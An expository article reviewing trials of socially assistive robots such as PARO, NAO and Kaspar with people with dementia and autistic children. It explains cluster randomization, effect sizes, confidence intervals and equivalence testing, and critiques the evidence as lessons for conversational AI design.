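# Lessons from socially assistive robotics for AI systems serving vulnerable users

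## Socially assistive robots and how their effects are measured

A socially assistive robot has a body but helps its user through social interaction rather than physical work. It may keep someone company, talk with them, respond when they stroke it, or lead them through an exercise. Researchers have tried these robots mostly with people with dementia, autistic children and lonely older adults. These groups differ a great deal, so a result from one may not hold for another. Dementia erodes memory and judgement. Autism is not in itself a cognitive impairment, although some autistic children also have an intellectual disability. Most lonely older adults have full mental capacity and can speak for themselves.

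### Where the term came from

The standard definition of socially assistive robotics comes from Feil-Seifer and Matarić's 2005 paper, *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics*. They observed that "assistive robot" had largely meant a machine that helps by physical contact, such as a robotic wheelchair or an arm that moves a patient's limb. Other engineers were building "socially interactive" robots, whose main purpose was interaction itself. Feil-Seifer and Matarić defined socially assistive robotics as the overlap between the two fields. Such a robot interacts closely with a person to give help and achieve measurable progress in recovery, rehabilitation or learning.

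Their leading example was stroke. In one effective therapy, a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the weakened arm, without touching it. A robot could do this coaching, and it would be safer and easier to test because it wouldn't touch the patient.

The same paper raised two problems that recur in later research. A robot can appeal to its user without producing any measurable benefit. And if the robot does not need to touch anyone, a computer might work just as well. Feil-Seifer and Matarić thought that having a body helps a robot engage people, but they left open whether engagement leads to better outcomes.

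### The machines

PARO is a furry robotic baby harp seal from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Most research on socially assistive robots for dementia uses it. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* reports that PARO has twelve touch sensors, three microphones and a set of motors. When someone pets it, it moves its tail, opens and closes its eyes and makes sounds like a real seal pup. US regulators classified it as a Class 2 medical device in 2009.

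NAO is a small two-legged humanoid with cameras, microphones and speakers that researchers can program. Pepper is a larger humanoid on wheels from the same French company, Aldebaran. According to The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025), Aldebaran sold about 20,000 NAOs and 17,000 Peppers. It stopped making Pepper in 2020 or 2021 and went into receivership in June 2025. Maxvision, a Chinese firm, bought its main assets a month later, and a new French subsidiary, Maxtronics, continues to develop and support NAO.

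Kaspar, from the University of Hertfordshire, is a humanoid robot about the size of a small child, with a simplified face and touch sensors on its body. Its makers have been adapting it for autistic children since 2005. Joy for All pets are battery-powered cats and dogs, much simpler and cheaper than PARO. BOCCO emo is a small Japanese tabletop robot that lets older people exchange messages with relatives and human operators.

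### One interaction, step by step

*Developing Kaspar* (Wood, Zaraki and colleagues, 2019) describes games, played with the robot Kaspar, that teach autistic children that another person may see something different from what they see themselves. In one game, the child chooses a toy animal and shows it to the robot.

A camera in Kaspar's eye captures the scene, and software identifies the toy by its colour and the size of the coloured patch. A second program uses the current game, the child's progress and Kaspar's last action to select a suitable behaviour, such as praise. The name of that behaviour appears on a screen in front of an adult, who approves or overrides it. Kaspar acts only after the adult has decided, using a stored file of positions for its 22 motors and matching voice recordings. The child responds, and the process repeats.

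Wood and colleagues kept the adult involved because automatic sensing was not reliable enough, and a wrong reaction from the robot could distress a child or encourage the wrong behaviour. When they tested the system at a school with four autistic children, poor lighting and similar problems interfered with object recognition, and a researcher had to step in. An earlier version of Kaspar had played a collaborative game without an operator, but the rigid format excluded children with greater support needs, who required someone to adjust the game during play.

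PARO needs no operator because its software moves it in response to touch and sound, but people still shape the session. In the largest PARO trial, reported in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), an assistant used a fixed script to introduce the seal to people with dementia, left them with it, and collected it 15 minutes later. In many other trials, a facilitator (a therapist, carer or researcher) stays and guides the session.

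Often a person also controls the robot without the user's knowledge, which researchers call a Wizard-of-Oz set-up. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* gives the example of Probo, a soft robot resembling an elephant. An operator controlled Probo throughout from a computer or tablet and could adapt at once when a child did something unexpected.

Hidden operators were common in autism research. A 2016 review, *Mapping Robots to Therapy and Educational Objectives for Children with Autism*, found them in 60% of studies and fully autonomous robots in 31%. They were less common in the 24 studies of robots for wellbeing covered by *Affective Robotics For Wellbeing* (2023). Six of those used a hidden operator, nine a partly autonomous robot and nine a fully autonomous one. Adults whom the child could see were usually involved too. *The use of social robots with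 children and young people* (Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies of autistic children and young people. In 38 of them an adult took part alongside the robot, typically controlling it from a laptop.

Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a person operates the robot remotely, measure the robot and its operator together, so part of any benefit may come from the operator's skill. Reviewers disagree about whether to include these studies. Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues (2023) excluded them from *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of devices for older people, on the ground that a remotely operated machine does not show how people interact with the device itself.

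### Comfort, practice and company

Researchers have proposed three ways these robots might help. One is by comforting people, as PARO is meant to do. Contact with animals can calm people with dementia, but Moyle and colleagues point out that a care home may be unable to admit animals because of hygiene or because some residents fear them. A robot that responds to stroking might soothe an agitated person in a similar way.

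Socially assistive robots are meant to help autistic children by letting them practise social skills. Human faces and voices change constantly, whereas a robot can repeat the same simple expression as often as a child needs and gradually raise the difficulty. Kouroupa and colleagues describe this predictability as favourable to learning. The argument also depends on the child then using the skills with other people.

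Company is the mechanism that matters most for lonely older adults. A robot might be a companion itself, or it might give people something to talk about with each other. A small Japanese study of care home residents with dementia suggests that these two effects can conflict. Takayanagi, Kirita and Shibata (2014), in *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia*, gave 30 residents one session with PARO and another with a stuffed toy lion, with a staff member present each time. Residents talked more to PARO than to the lion and showed more positive emotion. But the 19 residents with mild or moderate dementia talked more to the staff member when they had the lion. Takayanagi and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that PARO had eased the residents' loneliness, but it could equally mean that the robot replaced some of their conversation with staff.

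What a study has to measure also depends on how the robot is meant to help. If it is meant to comfort people, their mood or agitation should improve during the session. If it is meant to build social skills, the gains have to appear afterwards, when people interact with others. Relief from loneliness takes weeks to establish and is usually measured by self-report.

### Trials and comparison groups

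People's symptoms rise and fall on their own, and a visit from a friendly researcher can improve their mood. A randomized trial addresses the first problem by assigning people to treatments by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. In a cluster trial, researchers assign whole care homes or schools. Moyle and colleagues randomized 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents, rather than individual residents because people in the same home could easily have come across a robot meant for someone else. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, identified 34 randomized studies across all patient groups, of which 24 assigned individuals and 10 clusters.

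Clustering has a statistical price. Residents of the same home share staff and routines, so their results resemble each other, and each extra resident adds less information. The usual correction divides the number of participants by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of people per cluster and the ICC, or intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. For the agitation scores that staff filled in, Moyle and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.068. With about 15 residents per home the divisor is 1.95, so the 415 residents carried roughly as much information as 213 unrelated people. For most of the outcomes that researchers coded from video, the ICC was at or near zero and the loss was negligible.

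Even a randomized trial needs an active control to separate a robot's effect from that of the friendly visitor who brings it. An active control is a comparison group that gets something similar without the ingredient under test. Takayanagi's toy lion is a simple example, though the study was not randomized and the lion differed from the robotic seal in more than its lack of motors. Moyle and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the robotics by giving one group of homes PARO, another PARO with its robotic features disabled, and a third only usual care. Both PARO groups had a soft seal to hold and a visitor to bring it, so any advantage of the working seal should come from its movements, sounds and responses.

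Whether a robot appears to work can depend on the control it is compared with. Haltaufderheide and colleagues found evidence that PARO does better than usual care, but also two studies with very few differences between PARO and a plush or deactivated version. In autism research, the control is often a human therapist who does the same activities with the child. If such a trial finds no difference, the robot may have worked as well as the therapist, or neither may have worked. Other trials put the comparison group on a waiting list, so they cannot separate the robot's effect from that of the extra attention that comes with it.

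It is nearly impossible to hide from participants whether they have been given a robot, whereas patients in a drug trial can take identical pills without knowing which contains the medicine. Participants who hope the robot will help may therefore report feeling better, and carers with the same hope may report improvements when they fill in questionnaires on participants' behalf. Largely for this reason, Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias.

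Researchers can reduce the problem by not telling the people who score the outcomes which treatment each participant received. Each of Moyle's research assistants worked with only one group and did not know about the others. Residents with a motionless seal also had no reason to know that residents elsewhere had a moving one. In 38 of 40 studies of autistic children, however, Kouroupa and colleagues judged that the assessors knew which treatment a child had received.

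### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

Trials measure agitation, loneliness or social skill on many different scales, so a gain of four points in one trial cannot stand beside a gain of four points in another. An effect size solves this by expressing the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The simplest version is Cohen's d:

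d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the mean scores of the two groups, and s is their pooled standard deviation. In small samples d tends to come out slightly too large. Hedges g corrects for this, and Kim and Jeon chose it for that reason:

g = d × [1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. Suppose 20 people who used a robot average 34 on a wellbeing scale, 20 people in a control group average 30, and the standard deviation is 8. Then d = 4 / 8 = 0.50. The correction factor is 1 − 3/151 = 0.98, which gives g = 0.49.

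By a common convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.49 puts the average robot user above about 69% of the control group. But an effect size depends on the spread of scores as well as the benefit. If the participants had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 4, the same four-point difference would have given a d of 1.0.

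A single trial gives only an estimate of the true effect, and a confidence interval shows how far off chance might have made it. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. In the example, the interval runs from about −0.13 to 1.11, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. With ten people in each group, it would widen to about −0.37 to 1.33, and the studies that Kouroupa and colleagues reviewed averaged only about ten autistic participants. The interval accounts only for chance, not for bias from hopeful participants or from assessors who know who had the robot. It also doesn't give the range in which the true effect in a new care home or school is likely to fall, for which statisticians use a wider prediction interval.

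### Why designers of conversational AI look to this record

*Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) describes hidden operators as too costly and time-consuming to sustain, and developers have begun replacing them with large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. Conversational AI, software that talks with users by text or voice, offers comfort, practice and company to many of the people these robots serve, though usually without a body. Its designers face the question that Feil-Seifer and Matarić asked in 2005, whether a machine that people enjoy also does them good. Researchers have spent two decades testing this with robots.

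## Trials with people with dementia

Many carers find symptoms of dementia such as apathy, low mood, disturbed sleep and agitation harder to manage than memory loss. Agitation includes restlessness, wandering, rocking and repeated movements. Doctors often prescribe psychotropic drugs, which act on mood and behaviour, despite their known side effects and doubtful benefit. Researchers have therefore tested whether a robot, usually PARO, could calm people instead.

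### The Australian trial

Moyle and colleagues ran their trial, the largest with PARO, in care homes around Brisbane. The 415 residents were about 85 years old on average and scored about 7 out of 30 on a test of cognition, which indicates severe impairment. Nine homes received PARO (138 residents), ten received the switched-off seal (140), and nine continued with usual care (137). Residents in both seal groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks, between 1 and 5 pm, when agitation tends to peak. On average, they had between 24 and 26 of the 30 planned sessions.

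The assistants filmed each resident for half an hour at the start, in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and again in week 15, after the sessions had ended. During the ten weeks, they filmed residents in the seal groups for the 15 minutes before a session and the 15 minutes of the session. Coders measured how long a resident looked at the seal, talked to it, showed pleasure or anger, or behaved in an agitated way, then subtracted the pre-session figure from the session figure. Care staff also filled in the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, a 14-item questionnaire about how often the resident had been agitated over the previous two weeks.

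The comparison with the switched-off seal isolates the effect of the robotics, while the comparison with usual care also includes the effects of the visit and the soft toy. The trial cannot separate the effect of the toy from that of the visit, because residents in usual care had neither.

The table gives the differences between groups after ten weeks, with 95% confidence intervals, and Cohen's d for statistically significant differences. Positive figures favour the group named first, except on the staff questionnaire, where negative figures favour it.

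| Outcome | PARO against switched-off seal | PARO against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05), d = 0.61 | no seal to look at | no seal to look at |
| Talking to the seal | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40), d = 0.29 | no seal to talk to | no seal to talk to |
| Pleasure | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94), d = 0.20 | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) |
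| Reduction in agitation, from video | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79), d = 0.12 | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) |
| Agitation, from staff questionnaire | −0.99 (−5.76 to 3.78) | −1.89 (−5.81 to 2.02) | −0.90 (−5.92 to 4.11) |

Moyle and colleagues found that a working PARO seal held residents' attention better than a switched-off one. The average resident with a working seal looked at it more than about 73% of those with a switched-off seal looked at theirs (d = 0.61). But the working seal had no significant advantage in agitation or in any of the moods coded. Residents' faces were blank less often with either seal than with usual care, and the reduction was about the same for both.

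These results do not prove that the two seals work equally well. The interval for agitation on video runs up to 4.21, more than PARO's whole advantage over usual care. The best estimates suggest the switched-off seal achieved about 60% of PARO's small reduction in agitation (2.05 of 3.33) but less than a third of its gain in pleasure (0.32 of 1.12). If so, the visit and the soft toy accounted for most of the calming, while the robotics mattered more for enjoyment, but the intervals are too wide to be sure of either.

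Residents' enjoyment also faded faster than their attention. Compared with usual care, PARO's effect on pleasure was 0.78 in week 1, 0.60 in week 5 and 0.35 in week 10. Its advantage over the switched-off seal on pleasure was significant only in week 1, but its advantage in holding residents' gaze stayed at about 0.6 throughout and was, if anything, largest in week 10. An evaluation based on how much residents looked at the robot would have missed the decline in how much they seemed to enjoy it.

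Residents with PARO showed slightly more anger than residents in usual care in weeks 1 and 5 (d = 0.20 and 0.26). Moyle and colleagues reviewed the videos and traced the anger to a small group of residents and to events around the sessions. Some residents were angry that the assistant had interrupted what they were doing, that other residents kept handling PARO, or that the assistant took it away. None directed their anger at PARO, but the researchers regarded the anger as a possible adverse effect.

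### Why the video and the staff ratings disagree

PARO reduced agitation compared with usual care in video recordings, but not in staff ratings. The video covered only the time residents spent with the seal, while the staff questionnaire covered two weeks, in which a resident spent at most 90 minutes with it. Both measures could be right if the robot calmed people for a quarter of an hour but left the rest of their day unchanged.

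Missing data may also explain part of the gap. Many staff filled in only part of the questionnaire or none of it, and Moyle and colleagues list average changes for 209 of the 415 residents. They replaced missing scores with each resident's last recorded score, which makes any real change harder to detect. They had also planned the trial to detect a 25% reduction in agitation, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

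The video measure also has weaknesses. Coders could see whether a resident was holding a seal. Each coder worked on only one group, so a strict coder could make one group look worse than another. Differences in strictness are probably a minor problem, because coders agreed closely in reliability tests and each resident was compared with themselves a few minutes earlier.

Armbands that recorded movement provided a third measure of agitation. In *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns*, Moyle and colleagues report that after ten weeks, daytime steps had fallen by 269 more in the PARO group than in usual care (confidence interval 37 to 501). They found no effect on sleep. The daytime analysis included only the 175 residents who wore the armband long enough. The researchers interpreted the fall in steps as a sign of less restlessness, but for a frail person it could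 also mean less exercise.

### What the sessions cost

Mervin, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation*, calculated what the sessions cost the care provider. Over the trial, PARO cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the switched-off seal cost $37.26 more. The extra cost for each point of reduction in residents' staff-rated agitation scores was $13.01 for PARO and $12.85 for the switched-off seal.

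These figures work out to a reduction of about 3.9 points with PARO and 2.9 with the switched-off seal. Neither reduction was statistically significant, so the true cost per point could be far higher, and the seals may have produced no lasting reduction. Mervin and colleagues still considered both seals cost-effective because estimated costs for group activities and sensory therapies are much higher. Their figures give no strong reason to prefer PARO to the switched-off seal.

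Moyle and colleagues similarly suggested that homes with limited resources could use a soft toy, and that PARO should be used when staff are busy elsewhere, without replacing the time they spend with residents.

### Sessions with a facilitator

Moyle and colleagues left residents alone with PARO, a robotic seal, because a person had always encouraged the interaction in earlier PARO studies. Nobody could tell whether that person or the robot had produced the effect.

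Valentí Soler, Agüera-Ortiz and colleagues (2015), in *Social robots in advanced dementia*, dealt with this problem differently. They gave every group the same kind of therapy, so the control group lacked only the robot or animal. In a Spanish nursing home, therapists led 30- to 40-minute sessions of physical exercises, music and memory tasks twice a week for three months. In the first year, 101 residents had either the ordinary session or the same session with PARO or the small humanoid NAO. In the second year, 110 residents had either the ordinary session or one with PARO or a trained Labrador. The robot or dog moved from person to person, carrying the flash cards and other objects in a vest.

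Apathy fell slightly in both robot groups in the first year. The average score dropped from 48.4 to 44.7 with PARO and rose from 43.2 to 44.4 in the control group. The improvement did not recur in the second year, when quality of life worsened slightly with PARO and improved in the control group. Irritability rose with PARO in both years, although the groups already differed in irritability at the start of the second year. Residents who had NAO showed more delusions and declined on one of two cognitive tests. Neither robot did significantly better than the other, and the dog had no clear overall advantage over PARO.

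Little of this is firm evidence for or against the robots. Valentí Soler and colleagues made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, and warned that some results could be false positives. They also assigned whole living units to treatments, three units per treatment, but analysed the residents as if they were independent of one another. They described the changes as minimal. Adding a robot made little measurable difference when residents already had a therapist and a structured session.

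A Norwegian trial by Jøranson and colleagues had a more favourable result. They randomized ten nursing-home units, with 60 residents, to PARO or usual care. Trained local nurses led half-hour group sessions with the seal twice a week for 12 weeks. When the sessions ended, changes in agitation and depression did not differ significantly between the groups. Three months later they did, because symptoms had fallen in the PARO group and risen in the control group. The difference in agitation was 5.5 points and barely significant, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 10.97. It is hard to see why a robot would help more after it had gone than while residents were using it. The nurses' training might have changed how they cared for people afterwards, or the result might be due to chance.

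Liang, Piroth and colleagues (2017), in *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia*, studied people who still lived at home. Thirty people who attended two day centres in Auckland took part with their family carers, half of them in the PARO group. Two or three times a week for six weeks, researchers at the centres passed the seal around groups of three to six people and showed them how to stroke it. Each household in the PARO group also had a seal at home during those weeks. The control group did the centres' usual activities, such as bingo and quizzes.

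At the centres, observers recorded smiling or happy expressions in 82% of observations in the PARO group and 57% in the control group, and talking with staff or researchers in 47% and 26%. These were the only significant differences among 11 behaviours. Both p-values were just over 0.04, and the observers could see who had the robot. At home, Liang and colleagues found no benefit for agitation, other symptoms, blood pressure or a stress hormone measured in hair. However, most of the analyses included 24 people, so the trial could reliably detect only very large effects. It had been planned around an effect size of 1.15.

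None of these trials randomly assigned people to the same robot with or without a facilitator, so the facilitator's effect is uncertain. Comparing trials is a poor substitute because the sessions also differed in length, setting and whether people took part alone or in groups. The choice of control group also matters. In Norway, residents in the PARO group spent an extra hour a week with a nurse and other residents, and any benefit could have come from that. In Spain, the control group had the same therapist, and the robots' advantage was small and did not last into the second year.

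People may still need a facilitator to benefit socially from the seal. The extra conversation in Auckland was with staff and researchers, who would not have been there if people had used the seal alone. Many of the family carers said they needed to be present at home too, to supervise their relative and prompt them to interact with the seal.

### Cheap robot pets in British care homes

PARO costs about £5,000, which limits how many care homes can buy it. In *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* (2022), Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues tested the much cheaper Joy for All cats and dogs in eight homes in Cornwall. In January 2020 they gave four homes a cat and a dog each and let staff decide how to use them, which is closer to ordinary use than a fixed schedule of 15-minute sessions. The other four homes carried on as usual for four months. Staff diaries put the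 average interaction at 3.9 hours, and some residents kept a pet with them day and night.

The results looked much better than PARO's in Australia. On a 0 to 120 scale of psychiatric and behavioural symptoms, the average score fell from 19.2 to 9.6 in homes with the pets and rose from 16.6 to 19.4 in homes without them. Staff also found residents' symptoms less disruptive to their work. Bradwell and colleagues found no significant difference in communication or challenging behaviour.

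These results call for caution, partly because the staff who scored the residents knew whether their home had the robots and had been using them. Of the 83 residents who joined the study, 20 died before the four-month follow-up, as COVID-19 reached Britain. Fifteen of the 41 residents in homes with the robots died, compared with five of the 42 in the other homes. Bradwell and colleagues made enquiries and found nothing to suggest that the robots had caused the deaths, but they acknowledged that shared objects can carry infection. The deaths also distort the comparison, because the analysis covers only the 63 survivors. If the residents who died had more severe symptoms or would have deteriorated, the robot group would look healthier without them. The researchers also randomized eight homes but did not adjust for the similarity of residents within a home, so the p-value below 0.001 overstates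 the strength of the evidence.

A better trial might confirm that robots work best when people can keep them for hours at a time. Moyle and colleagues also suggested that longer, more frequent sessions might have had more effect. But Bradwell and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary stuffed animals, so their trial cannot show whether the robots' purring and barking made a difference.

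### Which residents respond

In every trial, some people liked the robot and others ignored or disliked it. In Auckland, seven of the 14 people who had PARO at home used it for more than half an hour a day. Two would not use it at all, and another kept switching it off. In Cornwall, about a quarter of the surviving residents never interacted with the pets.

Jones, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?*, examined why some of the 138 residents in the Australian trial's PARO group responded better to the robotic seal than others. People who had been less agitated at the start engaged more with the seal in week 10, and those with milder cognitive impairment showed more pleasure. Residents who had been very agitated at the start were still very agitated in week 10. Jones and colleagues concluded that homes should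 offer PARO only to people with low or moderate agitation.

This advice would exclude the people who most need calming, and the evidence for it is weak. Severely agitated people tend to remain more agitated than others regardless of treatment, so the strongest result is weak evidence about PARO's effect. Showing that the robot works less well for them would require comparing them with equally agitated residents in the other two groups, but this analysis used only the PARO group. The links with engagement and pleasure were also weak. If the reported figures are shares of variance, as they appear to be, initial agitation and cognition explained only 3% to 8% of the differences between residents.

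Other findings on severity conflict. In Liang and colleagues' study, the seven people who responded well to PARO averaged 43 out of 100 on a cognitive test, while seven who did not averaged 13. In Bradwell and colleagues' trial, however, residents who used the pets had more severe dementia than those who did not, averaging 33 compared with 15 on a scale where 54 is the most severe. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, a review of studies in care settings, describes the evidence as inconsistent and notes that researchers use different scales and cut-offs for the stages of dementia.

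Some of the conflict may arise because the studies covered different ranges of dementia severity. The residents in Cornwall who ignored the pets had mild dementia on average, and staff said that uninterested residents preferred games and other people's company. The poor responders in Auckland were severely impaired and may have been unable to make much sense of the seal. Robots might therefore suit people in between, who have lost some of their other activities but can still respond. No trial has tested this directly. The pandemic may also have affected who used the pets in Cornwall, because homes stopped passing them around and tended to keep them for particular residents.

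### Are the robots safer than drugs?

The argument for using the robots despite such modest results is that they carry little risk and might reduce the need for medication. A robot does not cause the side effects of a psychotropic drug and, unlike a live animal, does not bite or need feeding. Calming someone for only 15 minutes may still be worthwhile when the alternative is another dose or leaving them alone in distress.

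Several smaller studies support the claim about medication. *The Utilization of Robotic Pets in Dementia Care* (Petersen, Houston and colleagues, 2016) describes a US trial of PARO that, according to Moyle and colleagues, found less use of psychotropic and pain medication and lower anxiety and stress. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* (Bradley, Shanker and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the Norwegian trial, people with severe dementia who had PARO used less psychotropic medication than the control group and kept a stable quality of life. Another review, *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care*, describes a pilot trial of PARO with 43 residents who had dementia and chronic pain. They received fewer as-needed medicines, but their regular prescriptions did not change.

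The largest trial does not support this. Medication use in the Australian homes did not change significantly during the study or differ between the three groups. It did not change in Auckland either, though few people there took dementia-related medication. Staff decide when to give as-needed medicines and know who has the robot, so a fall in the use of these medicines could reflect staff expectations as much as the resident's condition. On the other hand, the Australian researchers did not ask doctors to reduce prescriptions, and 45 minutes a week with a robotic seal was unlikely to prompt them to. To find out whether a robot can replace some medication, researchers would need to compare a planned dose reduction with the robot to the same reduction without it.

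The risks appear low but not zero. Besides the anger in Australia and the uncertain rise in irritability in Spain, Liang and colleagues found that depressive symptoms increased in the PARO group after the robots were removed. A soft toy would cost less and might avoid some of these problems. In the only large trial to compare the two, the robot's proven advantage was that people looked at it and talked to it more.

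## Trials with autistic children

Carers use PARO to comfort people with dementia in the moment, whereas therapists working with autistic children usually want to teach a skill that the child will use later with other people. They use a robot on the theory that a simple, predictable partner makes the skill easier to practise. Van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, add that many autistic children find uncertainty hard to tolerate, find robots appealing, and may attend more to a robot than to a human trainer.

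Most of the trials teach joint attention, imitation or turn-taking. Joint attention means sharing attention to an object or event with someone else. A child can respond to another person's cue, by following their gaze or pointing finger, or initiate joint attention, by showing someone a toy. Imitation is copying another person's movements, sounds or actions. Turn-taking means acting, waiting while the partner acts, and then acting again. Children build more complex social skills on all three.

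*DREAM Lite* (2021) describes how the robot NAO teaches joint attention and turn-taking. In the joint attention exercise, NAO indicates an object to its left or right, and the child has to look at it. The robot turns its head, points and speaks at easier levels, but only turns its head at the hardest level. In the turn-taking exercise, the child and the robot take turns picking cards that show their favourite foods or activities. For imitation, *A Systematic Review of Robotic Rehabilitation for Cognitive Training* describes a system in which children copy a robot's arm, foot, neck and torso movements.

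### The DREAM trials

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials from DREAM, a European research project. In the first, 69 children with a mean age of 4.4 years attended 12 sessions in a clinic, two a week. In the second, 63 children with a mean age of 5.9 years had five sessions with a simpler, portable set-up designed for schools and homes. Robot-assisted therapy and standard treatment had equivalent outcomes in both trials. In the first, children were also significantly more engaged with the robot.

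The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that the researchers measured engagement by the children's smiling and eye contact. In the second trial, children imitated a robot better than they imitated a person.

MedPath's *DREAM Project Trial* reproduces the registration of what appears to be the first trial, although with eight planned sessions rather than 12. Both groups were to receive the same treatment, based on applied behaviour analysis, a family of therapies that teach behaviour in small steps and reward each success. A therapist delivered it to one group, and a partly autonomous robot supervised by a therapist delivered it to the other. The trial therefore compared two play partners, with an adult in the room either way. Equivalent outcomes under supervision do not show that the robot could work without a therapist present,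 although David and colleagues hope that robots will reduce therapists' workload.

Under the registered outcome measures, clinicians were to rate how well each child imitated, shared attention and took turns with "the play partner (robotic or human agent)". A clinician who watches a child play with a robot knows which treatment the child had. And if the children in the robot group were tested with the robot, equal scores would mean that they did as well with a robot as the other children did with a person, but they might do worse with a person.

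### What an equivalence result can show

An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference between two treatments does not prove them equally good. An equivalence trial puts the burden of proof the other way round. Before seeing the data, the researchers choose a margin, Δ, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then have to rule out any larger difference in either direction. With the usual 5% error rate for each direction, both of these conditions must hold:

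d − 1.645 × SE > −Δ and d + 1.645 × SE < Δ

Here d is the effect size and SE is its standard error, which measures how far chance might have shifted d. In other words, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −Δ and Δ.

For two groups with similar scores, the standard error is roughly √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). With 69 children split 34 and 35, it is 0.24, so the interval extends about 0.40 either side of the observed difference. Even if both groups had the same average score, a trial of this size could establish equivalence only with a margin above 0.40. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the treatments are equal, the margin would have to be about 0.70, which is closer to a large effect than to a moderate one. Adjusting for each child's starting score would reduce these figures, by nearly 30% if starting and final scores correlate at 0.7. Without that adjustment, researchers would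 need about 430 children per group to rule out differences as small as 0.2. A trial the size of David and colleagues' can therefore rule out a large disadvantage for the robot but is unlikely to rule out a small one.

The margin also has to be smaller than the benefit of the standard treatment. If standard therapy improves a skill by 0.3 standard deviations and the margin is 0.4, a robot that taught the children nothing could count as equivalent.

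David and colleagues did not include an untreated group, so nobody can tell how much of the children's progress came from either treatment. According to The Star, they acknowledged this and want to include one in a future study. Some of the progress could have come from normal development, since four-year-olds develop quickly and the first trial's sessions took about six weeks, or from the children getting used to the tests. The missing group matters more in the second trial, because two treatments that each achieve little in five sessions would also look equivalent. Researchers have an ethical reason to avoid untreated groups, since early help may matter, but a waiting list would have allowed every child to have the therapy eventually.

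### A Dutch trial with four kinds of rater

Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues added a robot to Pivotal Response Treatment, an established therapy. An adult sets up a situation around something the child wants, waits for the child to communicate or prompts them to, and rewards any good attempt with the thing itself, so a child who asks for a ball gets the ball. The therapist mostly teaches parents to do this at home.

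The trial included 73 children aged three to eight with an IQ of at least 70. Twenty-five had the therapy alone, 25 had it with the robot NAO, and 23 had usual care, which could include family therapy, social skills groups or medication. The therapy consisted of 20 weekly sessions. A therapist operated NAO during the first 15 minutes of the 14 sessions that parent and child attended together, so each child in the NAO group was due to spend a total of three and a half hours with the robot.

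Parents and teachers filled in the Social Responsiveness Scale, a 65-item questionnaire about everyday social behaviour. Psychiatrists rated each child's overall improvement, and clinicians gave the children the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a set of standard play and conversation tasks. Neither the psychiatrists nor the clinicians knew which treatment each child had received. The table shows the percentage of children who improved by the researchers' criterion for each measure.

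| Rater | Treatment hidden from rater | Therapy with robot | Therapy alone | Usual care | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, three months after treatment | No | 50% | 12% | 20% | Yes |
| Teachers, three months after treatment | No | 37% | 17% | 22% | No |
| Psychiatrists, three months after treatment | Yes | 71% | 48% | 46% | No |
| ADOS clinicians, at end of treatment | Yes | 64% | 14% | 22% | Yes |

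Parents' average scores showed a large advantage for the robot over therapy alone (d = 0.88), but teachers' ratings showed no detectable difference. The raters disagree less than the last column suggests. The robot group did best on every measure, and with about 20 to 25 children per group, a gap like 71% against 48% can easily arise by chance.

Hiding the treatment also worked better for some measures than for others. The psychiatrists relied on information from each child's therapist, who knew which treatment the child was getting and had been told not to reveal it. The ADOS clinicians saw the children themselves, so their result is the best evidence for the robot. But that result is the number of children who moved to a lower severity category, and a change of one point can be enough to move a child.

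The trial's main weakness is that only one therapist, a joint first author of the paper, had trained to use the robot, so the robot group's gains may be due to that therapist's skill. Better coaching of parents is unlikely to explain the gains. At the end of treatment, parents in the robot group used the techniques correctly 20% of the time, compared with 36% in the group without the robot. The robot group's parents had spent the first 15 minutes of each joint session watching instead of practising.

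The timing is also puzzling, because parents' average ratings differed significantly between the groups three months after treatment ended but not when it ended. The Norwegian trial of PARO had the same pattern. The children's families could start other treatments during those three months, so the later ratings do not isolate the robot's effect.

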